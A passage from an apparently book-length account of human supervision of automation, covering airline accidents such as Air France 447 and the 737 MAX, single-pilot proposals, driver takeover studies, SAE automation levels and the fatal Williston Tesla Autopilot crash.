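While drone designers were trying to have one person supervise more aircraft, airlines were still having accidents in which crews misunderstood their automation. In some of these accidents, manufacturers and regulators had also assumed pilots would recognise a fault and respond within seconds.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots, and the less experienced one was flying. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders 23 months later, and the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the sequence of events in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

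An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the A330's three probes, so the measured speed fell sharply while the real speed hardly changed. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds and discard one that differs too much from the others. If the remaining two also disagree, or the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers change the control law.

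A control law is the set of rules that the computers apply to the pilot's stick movements. The A330's normal law includes envelope protection like the A320's, which keeps the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) below the point where the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Under alternate law that protection disappears, and the pilots get a spoken warning, "Stall, stall", instead. The nose still responds to the stick much as before, so the pilots may not feel the difference.

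| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autothrust also disconnects. The pilot flying pulls the nose up, and the stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, and then mentions alternate law |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full power and keeps pulling the nose up |
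| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet per minute |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The pilot flying pushes the nose down, and the warning starts again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The first pull did the most damage. An aircraft that climbs without extra power pays for the height with speed:

new speed = √(old speed² − 2 × g × height gained)

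A climb of 3,000 feet would slow an A330 by about 80 knots from 461 knots through the air, a typical speed at that height. The aircraft lost more because drag rises with the angle of attack. In cruise, its wing was only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning, and each degree corresponds to about 25 knots.

The stall warning then misled the crew. The computers ignore the angle-of-attack sensors when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to give valid readings. In the stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped, although the angle of attack was around 40 degrees. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded. At least twice, he apparently reacted by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

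The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned. The on-and-off warning therefore matters less in explaining the crash than the 54 seconds when the warning sounded continuously and nobody mentioned it. The BEA suggested several reasons why nobody did. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The crew got no message that the speed readings disagreed, and the speed display no longer marked the stall limit. The pilot may also have thought he was flying too fast, or believed that an Airbus couldn't stall.

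The flight director may also have led him to pull back. Its bars had disappeared when the airspeed readings were lost, then returned automatically in a different mode, which indicated he should climb at 1,400 feet per minute. Neither copilot announced the change. The recorders did not store the position of the bars, so the BEA had to reconstruct it and could conclude only that the bars had probably influenced him. Because Airbus sidesticks move independently, the other two men could not feel him pulling.

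Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise before, and the BEA found that they too tended to dismiss the stall warning as false and failed to apply the procedure for unreliable speed. That is strong evidence against blaming the accident on two unusually poor pilots. Airbus and the authorities had classed the loss of speed readings as a "major" failure, a middle category of severity, because they assumed that crews would steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded that this whole sequence failed, because a crew that can't steady the aircraft can't complete the other steps either. It recommended regular training in manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack.

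French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. A lower court cleared both companies in 2023, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them of involuntary manslaughter, held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) pointed out that the public prosecutor had argued against a conviction.

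### Asiana 214

In July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, was too high and selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. But the crew had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. The captain switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

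In that mode, pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle to "hold", where it no longer controls speed. The pilot expected it to add power if the aircraft became too slow, as it does in most other modes. The target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103 before its tail hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent and failing to monitor the speed. It also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for not explaining the autothrottle well enough. The case closely resembles the altitude captures that Curry watched on the 767 about thirty years earlier. In both, a pilot gave a reasonable command, an earlier setting changed its effect, and only a small label on a display showed the change.

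### What pilots forget

Pilots had worried since the 1980s that automation would erode their skill at flying by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) divided that skill into two parts, based on a 1971 study of people who had learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months. Those people could still read the instruments and work the controls, but had lost much of their ability to remember procedures, keep track of their position and recognise faults.

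The new participants were 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. In a simulator, they flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with different amounts of automation. The copilot worked for the experimenters and did what the pilot asked, but never pointed out a mistake.

The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off. On the arrival and approach, flying by hand made no significant difference to how often they strayed from their course, height or speed. During the abandoned landing they did worse with partial automation, missing 12 of 32 speed targets with the flight director and autothrottle on, but only 2 of 32 with both off.

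The pilots had much more trouble with the mental work. Without the flight management computer, they had to work out their position from radio beacons and a paper chart. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly switched off the system that would have announced them.

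| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Worked out the problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned height |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The last fault resembles the one on Air France 447. Most of these pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five of the 16 added power, and half of the 16 set off the warning four times or more. Pilots who said they had practised puzzling faults in training did no better.

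About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, but only 7 per cent of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the last fault (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing, but lose them if they daydream while it works.

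That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, so their errors might not reflect a decline, and pilots who find navigation difficult may be more inclined to let their attention drift. The distinction between manual and mental skills is better supported, because it is consistent with the 1971 study. It also qualifies Bainbridge's warning that operators lose manual skill without practice. An airline that has its pilots occasionally fly an approach by hand, with the map and flight director on, may be giving them practice in the skill that needs it least.

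### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift, and the control column became too light to meet the certification rules. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to push the nose down in those conditions.

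MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. If the measured angle of attack was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds to lower the nose. A pilot could stop it with the trim switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manuals.

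On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. After takeoff from Jakarta the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less firmly. The aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, while a third pilot was riding in the cockpit. That crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

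On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The crew knew about MCAS from the bulletin Boeing issued after the first crash, and they switched off the electric trim as it advised. But they were flying so fast that the force of the air made the tail too hard to move with the hand wheel. They turned the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

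Boeing had judged an unwanted activation in normal flight to be a "major" hazard, the same category regulators had given the loss of airspeed on the A330. That category allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor. The judgement assumed that a pilot would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. At 2.5 degrees in nine seconds, the tail would have moved only about 1.1 degrees by then. A US House of Representatives committee later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

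In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board explained why the assumption was too optimistic. Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail but left out the other effects of a bad sensor. In both accidents a stall warning began to shake the captain's control column around takeoff, and alerts showed that speed and altitude readings disagreed. Like the Air France crew, the pilots had to identify the right fault among several alarms before they could respond correctly.

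Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts only once for each high reading, and never moves the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid because airlines wanted to move pilots cheaply from older 737s.

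In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the control surfaces without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and its safety assessments must use realistic estimates of how long pilots take to respond. New airliner designs also need an alerting system that helps crews decide which problem to deal with first. Congress later let Boeing finish certifying two more versions of the MAX without one, provided that it made other safety improvements. The clause on response times is the most important for supervisors of automation in general, because it makes manufacturers justify their assumptions about human delay.

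### One pilot in the cruise, or in the whole flight

Manufacturers were proposing to use one pilot while regulators were learning not to expect too much of two. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, describes two stages of this change. In extended minimum crew operations, two pilots take off and land together, but one rests away from the flight deck for long parts of the cruise. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole trip.

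On long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. The first stage of crew cuts would remove some of those extra pilots, and the second would cut crews on short flights from two pilots to one. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, Airbus and Dassault asked Europe's aviation regulator in 2017 to examine single-pilot flight. Airbus later worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long flight by 2025. Supporters argue that little happens during cruise, that airlines are short of pilots and would save money, and that cockpit crews have already shrunk from five people in the 1950s to two.

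Most proposals for single-pilot flight include help from the ground. Airline operations centres already follow each flight's weather, fuel and technical problems, and a trained pilot there could check the lone pilot's decisions or take over if that pilot collapsed. In the 2010s, NASA researchers studied arrangements in which one person on the ground follows many routine flights but gives full attention to any that gets into trouble.

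The savings depend on how often two flights need full attention at once. Suppose one person follows ten flights, each of which needs full attention for 0.1 per cent of the time. There are 45 possible pairs, so two flights will need help together for about 45 × 0.001², or 0.0045 per cent of the time. That is about 24 minutes a year for a desk that handles ten flights around the clock. This estimate assumes that the problems are unrelated, but a line of storms or a failed data link could affect several flights together. The person on the ground would also face the delays, narrow view and lost links that had caused trouble for drone crews, and would have to guard against someone hijacking the link.

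Air France 447 gives some idea of how much a pilot who joins an emergency late can help. The captain returned less than a minute after the first call. He had far more experience than either copilot and could see the instruments and question his colleagues, but he never identified the stall. A pilot on the ground, or one who had just woken in a bunk, would start with no better understanding of the situation. Supporters of smaller crews can answer that two pilots were at the controls throughout the emergency and did not save the aircraft.

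### The European study and what followed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both stages from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) evaluated simulator experiments on how the one-pilot cruise affects workload, situation awareness and decisions, in normal flight and after failures. Another part of the project, EASA's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, covered fatigue, boredom and how long people stay groggy after waking.

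The study concluded in June 2025 that equal safety between a one-pilot cruise and a normal crew "can currently not be demonstrated" (quoted in African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current cockpits couldn't adequately reduce: a pilot falling ill, fatigue, drowsiness, and having no colleague to check each decision.

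AFM's headline overstates the finding. The researchers concluded only that nobody can yet show that one pilot is as safe as two, not that one is less safe, and they left open whether better equipment could change that. EASA has since paused its work on new rules, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Before it reconsiders letting one pilot fly the cruise phase alone, EASA wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups.

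Pilots' unions welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association had called the idea a gamble with safety, and after the study it said the idea had stalled for the time being, FLYER reported. The unions are also defending jobs, and the manufacturers and airlines have money to gain, so neither side's confidence is strong evidence. However, Casner's experiment supports the unions' point about cross-checking. Flying with a copilot who never spoke up, five of 16 experienced pilots failed to compare a faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five left their assigned altitude. An ordinary copilot, looking at a separate altimeter, might well have noticed the error.

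In late 2026 airliners still fly with two pilots at the controls, and US rules require at least two on scheduled airline flights. On 28 September 2026 the FAA also announced that it would stop letting single pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that it had certified for two, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Over 18 years these jets had crashed about twice as often with one pilot as other Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft, which one pilot may fly. The FAA had to estimate how many pilots were on board in some cases. It also found falsified training records, so poor training may explain part of the difference. If the aircraft explains the rest, a rule change alone will not make a cockpit designed for two people safe for one.

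## Cockpit research applied to cars, from 1995

Most drivers work alone, an arrangement that aviation regulators have so far refused to allow on airliners. In the mid-1990s, as carmakers prepared to sell adaptive cruise control, a few psychologists who knew the accident record of automated cockpits began to ask how well a lone driver would supervise the system.

### From fly-by-wire to drive-by-wire

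*From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire* (Stanton and Marsden, 1996) assumed that car designers were following aviation's example, and used the record of aircraft automation to predict what would go wrong on the road. Popular forecasts were more optimistic. In 1989 a British science publication had said that drivers in 2000 would be able to "watch an in-car video or snooze".

The case for automating driving was partly about safety, since drivers caused most accidents. Stanton and Marsden took a list of 27 common driving errors and could name a device that might prevent each one. But they found little evidence that drivers were overloaded except in unusual conditions. Airlines needed automation to operate, whereas in a car it was an optional extra that could also help a salesman. From the experience of pilots, they expected four kinds of trouble:

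- **Disappointing benefits.** Automation could make the easy parts of driving boring and the hard parts harder.
- **Reliability.** Drivers would stop using a system that often failed. They would rely too heavily on a dependable one, for example by using adaptive cruise control away from motorways.
- **Lost skill.** Drivers would get less practice at the tasks they had to take back when the system couldn't cope.
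- **Designs that cause errors.** Drivers would set the wrong speed or following distance, or confuse the system's modes.

The evidence for this list came from aircraft accidents and incidents, not from drivers. Its most specific warning was about modes. Stanton and Marsden expected mode errors mainly where one control had several functions and the driver couldn't easily see the current mode. A car meets both conditions if the same buttons operate ordinary and adaptive cruise control and the display doesn't clearly show which is on. A later article, *To automate or not to automate*, still counted mode errors among the new mistakes that automation had introduced, and attributed such problems to systems that leave people part of the job.

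Stanton and Marsden recommended what they called co-operative automation, in which the car brakes or steers only if the driver doesn't, and the driver can override it. Fitts and his colleagues had proposed much the same division of work in 1951, with people doing the task and machines checking them. Automatic emergency braking now works roughly this way.

In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris took up another question from aviation, whether the person or the computer should have final authority. Anti-lock brakes resemble the firm limits on an Airbus, because the driver can't override them by pressing the pedal harder. Adaptive cruise control is closer to Boeing's approach, because the driver can cancel it by touching the brake.

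### A cruise control that failed

Stanton, Young and McCaulder tested part of the prediction in a driving simulator and published the result in 1997. Twelve people drove with adaptive cruise control, which reduced their mental workload. Then the system failed and accelerated towards the car in front. Four of the 12 did not take back control in time to avoid a collision.

With so few people, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10 and 65 per cent. The result does show that some drivers will fail to stop a car that is doing something obviously wrong, even with the brake pedal in its usual place. The failure was easy to see, unlike the gentle autopilot failure that the Eastern crew missed over the Everglades. The drivers' lower workload had not left them better prepared to respond.

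### How long a takeover takes

Adaptive cruise control still required drivers to watch the road. By the early 2010s, engineers wanted cars that would let drivers look away and alert them when they needed to take over. The engineers had to know how long drivers would take to resume control, because that determines how far ahead the car's sensors must detect hazards.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The experimenters told them the automated driving system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it called for them, and gave them a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved away to reveal a crash blocking the lane. A tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over, either five or seven seconds before impact. Another 17 people drove the same route by hand,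 with no warning. After exclusions, the analysis covered 28 of the first group and 13 of the second.

| | 5 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time until deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average acceleration or braking force, after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| The same measure for people driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

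Drivers with two more seconds started braking about one second later, so they gained only about a second for the manoeuvre. Few in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a second accident. Even with seven seconds, the automated group made harsher manoeuvres than people driving by hand who had only five. But the comparison groups were very small, with usable data from five and eight drivers, and the young BMW employees in the main group may have been faster than the average driver.

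A speed of 30 metres per second, or 67 miles per hour, shows what these delays mean on the road. In five seconds the car covers 150 metres. If the driver only brakes, the braking needed to stop before an obstacle is

braking needed = speed² / (2 × distance left)

where the distance left is the speed multiplied by the time remaining after the driver reacts.

| Warning | Distance at 30 m/s | Braking needed if the driver takes 2.7 s | Braking needed if the driver takes 3.6 s |
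|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 150 m | 6.5 m/s² | 10.7 m/s² |
| 7 s | 210 m | 3.5 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² |
| 10 s | 300 m | 2.1 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |

Cars can usually brake at about 8 to 10 m/s² on a dry road, and less on a wet one. If the driver has five seconds' warning, a delay of 0.9 seconds is therefore enough to turn a hard stop into a collision, but with ten seconds' warning the same delay hardly matters.

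The two reaction times in the table come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, and 3.61 seconds where drivers had been holding a device such as a phone.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of cause. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. A visual task on a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds, so part of the delay from a phone may come from having to put it down. Drivers' second takeover in an experiment was about a second faster than their first. Age had no consistent effect.

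Average takeover times for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no need to hurry. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites earlier work in which drivers took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to resume control when they were under no time pressure. A long takeover time therefore doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have acted sooner. Zhang and colleagues wanted future experiments to separate what drivers can do from what they feel they need to do.

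Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that the meta-analysis used group averages, while collisions involve the slowest individuals. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82). The meta-analysis did not measure how well people drove after taking over, and only five of its 129 studies used a real car.

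### Eyes on the road, and still a crash

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether making drivers watch the road is enough to keep them safe. In three test-track experiments, a total of 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

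Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The experimenters had also told them what the system couldn't do and that they were responsible for supervising it. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had seen the danger but expected the car to deal with it. In Endsley's terms for situation awareness, they perceived the object but predicted the wrong outcome. Further analysis of the same 76 drivers supports this. Those who hit the object reacted later at every step, and all of them had reported high trust in the automation. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them respond earlier.

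The 28 per cent figure is not a reliable forecast for public roads, because drivers on a test track may assume that the experimenters would not let them come to harm, and a driver might sensibly choose to run over a bag instead of swerving. But the result is a serious problem for any carmaker that relies on a camera to check where drivers are looking, because the camera cannot detect that a driver watching the obstacle is waiting for the car to brake.

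### Pilots and drivers

Airline pilots had misunderstood their automation in similar ways, despite much more preparation. *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016) used aviation's experience to argue that drivers would have even more trouble with automation that does most of the driving. Norman had long argued that the middle stage between manual and fully automatic driving would be the most dangerous. The table compares a pilot at a US airline with an ordinary driver.

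| | Airline pilot | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Usually 1,500 flight hours before joining an airline, then a medical examination every 6 or 12 months | A driving test, perhaps decades ago |
| Training | A course on the particular aircraft and its automation, then regular simulator sessions | None required for the automation |
| Time available | Often minutes in cruise, seconds near the ground | Usually seconds |
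| Crew | A second pilot, who monitors while the first one flies | Usually nobody |
| Procedures | Checklists, and a rule at many airlines to call out mode changes | An owner's manual |

Drivers have some advantages over pilots. They can stop at the side of the road. Many also drive by hand on most days, so they are less likely than long-haul pilots to lose manual skill, at least while they use automation only on motorways.

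Casner and Hutchins proposed closing part of the gap with minimum training standards for drivers of partly automated cars. The Volvo experiment suggests that explaining a system's limits may have limited effect, since the drivers who hit the object had been told about them. Practice might help more. In the meta-analysis, people were quicker at their second takeover, although some of them may have been expecting it. Training also has to work for every driver, and few of the more than 230 million licensed drivers in the United States will ever use a simulator.

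### Why Google stopped asking drivers to take over

Google had already met the problem in its self-driving cars, which it let employees outside the project use on freeways in 2012. The employees agreed to watch the road and be ready to take over, and cameras inside the cars recorded them. Google later described one employee who turned round to look for a phone charger on the back seat while the car was travelling at 65 miles per hour. In 2017 John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told reporters that people had also napped, put on make-up and used their phones. He said that people who had lost track of the situation found it hard to take over.

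Google decided to build a car that would never need its occupant to take over, rather than add alarms and driver monitoring as carmakers later did. In 2014 it showed a prototype without a steering wheel. The reasoning resembles Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants, because a more reliable car would leave its driver less prepared for the failures that remained.

Google did not publish the trial as an experiment, and a few recordings can't show how often an average driver would behave this way. But the employees' behaviour is more worrying because they had promised to pay attention and knew that cameras were filming them. In 2021, Reagan and colleagues reported a similar but slower change in a four-week trial on public roads, in which volunteers drove a Volvo with a system that steered and controlled speed. In the second part of the trial, the volunteers were more likely to do something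 else with their eyes and hands while using the system than they had been at first, or than they were when driving manually.

Google's decision removed the supervisor only from the finished product. Its engineers still needed trained people to watch the cars during testing.

### Six levels for cars

Other companies went on developing cars that share the driving with a person, and they needed terms for the different arrangements. In 2014 SAE International published J3016, a six-level scale that classifies an automated feature by who does each part of the driving.

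| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | If the automation can't continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Warnings and emergency braking |
| 1: driver assistance | Car does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2: partial | Car | Driver | Driver | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3: conditional | Car | Car | Driver, when the car asks | A system for certain motorways that lets the driver watch a film |
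| 4: high | Car | Car | Car | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5: full | Car, anywhere a person could drive | Car | Car | None on sale |

Levels 3 and 4 apply only within set conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. The most important boundary for supervision is between Levels 2 and 3. The car does the same steering and braking at both levels, but at Level 3 the driver is allowed to stop watching the road.

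SAE's levels most closely followed a set of categories that a group led by Tom Gasser wrote for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute in 2012. Gold and colleagues used the group's definition of "highly automated" driving, which requires the car to give the driver enough time to take over and is close to SAE's Level 3. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels were a less direct influence, from which later scales took the idea of ranking automation in levels.

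The ten levels apply to a single decision. SAE's scale divides up the whole job of driving, which makes it a little closer to the four-stage model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. The scales also differ in what happens when a person does nothing. At level 6 on the older scale, the machine goes ahead with its plan, whereas at SAE Level 3 it has prompted the driver to take over and may be about to stop driving.

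### The dispute over levels

Before SAE published its scale, the Defense Science Board, a group of experts that advises the Pentagon, had recommended that the US military stop using levels. The Board reviewed work on autonomy in 2012 and concluded that levels had not helped designers much and drew their attention to the computer instead of to how the computer and the person work together. A drone mission has several phases and several people with different jobs, so a single number can't describe it. The Board wanted designers to set out who does which part of the thinking, how this changes during a mission, and the drawbacks of each arrangement.

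Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected to the ladder itself because, on a single scale, every step towards more automation is a step away from human control. In 2020 he proposed using two scales, one for automation and one for human control, so that a design could score highly on both. A modern digital camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure but lets the photographer choose the picture and change the settings.

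Shneiderman's argument works well for tools that a person uses from moment to moment. It applies less easily to a car at Level 3, because Level 3 automation is meant to let the driver do something else. A driver who is watching a film has little control over the car, however well its interface is designed.

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* printed an article by David Kaber together with responses from other researchers. Kaber had run experiments on levels of automation since the 1990s, but now questioned what such frameworks take for granted. He wanted models that could predict how people would perform with a particular design, which a list of categories can't do by itself. The responses divided roughly as follows:

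- Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who studied nuclear control rooms, thought researchers might do better to give up levels altogether.
- Christopher Miller, one of the inventors of the playbook interface for drones, warned that cutting a varied set of choices into a few steps loses information.
- Mica Endsley replied that designers can't avoid deciding how much of each function to automate, so they need some way to describe that decision.
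- Christopher Wickens defended stages and levels on their experimental record.

Wickens had the defenders' best evidence, the 2014 meta-analysis, although Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that its results applied to real work. But the critics had no better general method for predicting performance. Following the Board's advice to set out each person's role means more work for designers on each system, and it doesn't let them predict the result.

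For cars, the scale is more useful to lawyers than to designers. A court or regulator can use a car's level to determine whether the driver had a duty to watch the road, but not whether the driver could realistically have done so. Two Level 2 cars can differ greatly in how clearly they show their mode, how they check the driver's attention and how abruptly they disengage. Canellas and Haga (2020) went further in *Unsafe At Any Level*, saying that the levels adopted by the US road-safety agency were a liability for both design and regulation.

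The scale can also mislead drivers, because a level describes the feature in use at a given moment. A car might offer Level 3 on one stretch of motorway and Level 2 on the next. A driver who misses the change, and so doesn't go back to watching the road, has made the kind of mode error that Stanton and Marsden predicted.

### How much warning is enough?

At Level 3, safety depends on the time budget, the time between the car's request for the driver to take over and the point where the automation can no longer continue. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found suggested budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, with no agreed figure.

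Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the experiments. Nine of the studies that Liang and colleagues list tried more than one budget, and in six of those the researchers recommended the longest they had tried. A study that compares four seconds with eight can show that eight is better, but not that eight is enough. Researchers also judged success differently. Older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. In another study, researchers wanted takeovers to be both safe and efficient, tried budgets of up to a minute, and found ten seconds acceptable.

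More warning isn't always better. If a takeover request comes long before any visible reason for it, the driver may think it is a false alarm. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the warning time grows past what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. They describe only this general shape and give no formula for the best warning time.

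They therefore propose a budget that changes with the driver and the road:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to steer or brake after taking over, and allows for errors in the prediction. In the listed studies, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the suggested budgets left another 6.00 seconds on average. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 260 metres in the total of 8.65 seconds. The six seconds is a rough guide at best, because the recommended budgets depended so much on what was tested in each experiment.

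A car would have to monitor its driver to predict takeover time. Liang and colleagues found strong evidence for sensors that detect whether the driver's hands and feet are ready, and weaker evidence for eye-tracking cameras and heart rate monitors. Wrong predictions would do the most harm to slow drivers, whom an adaptive time budget is supposed to protect.

Results from real cars also differ from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. These were test drivers employed to supervise the car, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly a customer who has been reading would take over.

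Regulators have still had to choose a minimum warning time. United Nations Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their own lane and speed, requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rules now allow, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. It can give that much notice of a motorway exit on its map, but not of a crash hidden by another vehicle, so the regulation requires the car to handle sudden hazards itself. Level 2 cars are not required to do this, and the drivers on the Volvo test track got no request to take over because the automation had not detected that it needed help.

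## Crashes with a human supervisor in the car, from 2016

In May 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died in much the same situation that the drivers on the Volvo test track had faced. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had investigated the drone crash at Nogales and the Asiana landing at San Francisco, examined this crash and, over the next four years, several more in which a person was supposed to be supervising the car.

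### Williston: a truck that the car did not detect

The Tesla was travelling at 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. A truck coming the other way turned left across its lane. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. It was a clear afternoon, and a witness said nothing had blocked either driver's view.

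According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's data showed no sign that the system had detected the truck. The car therefore did not slow down, sound its collision warning or apply its emergency brakes. Nothing in the car had broken, and none of the manufacturers that regulators asked had designed the emergency braking in their models through 2016 to respond to crossing traffic.

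The driver did nothing either. His last action was to raise the cruising speed, nearly two minutes before the crash, and investigators could not establish why he was inattentive. But the data did show how he had used Autopilot during the 41-minute trip:

- Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.
- The longest stretch without his hands was nearly six minutes, or almost seven miles at the 70 mph he had set for much of the trip.
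- Seven times the display told him to hold the wheel, and six times he waited until a chime sounded. He never let the warnings reach the second, louder chime.

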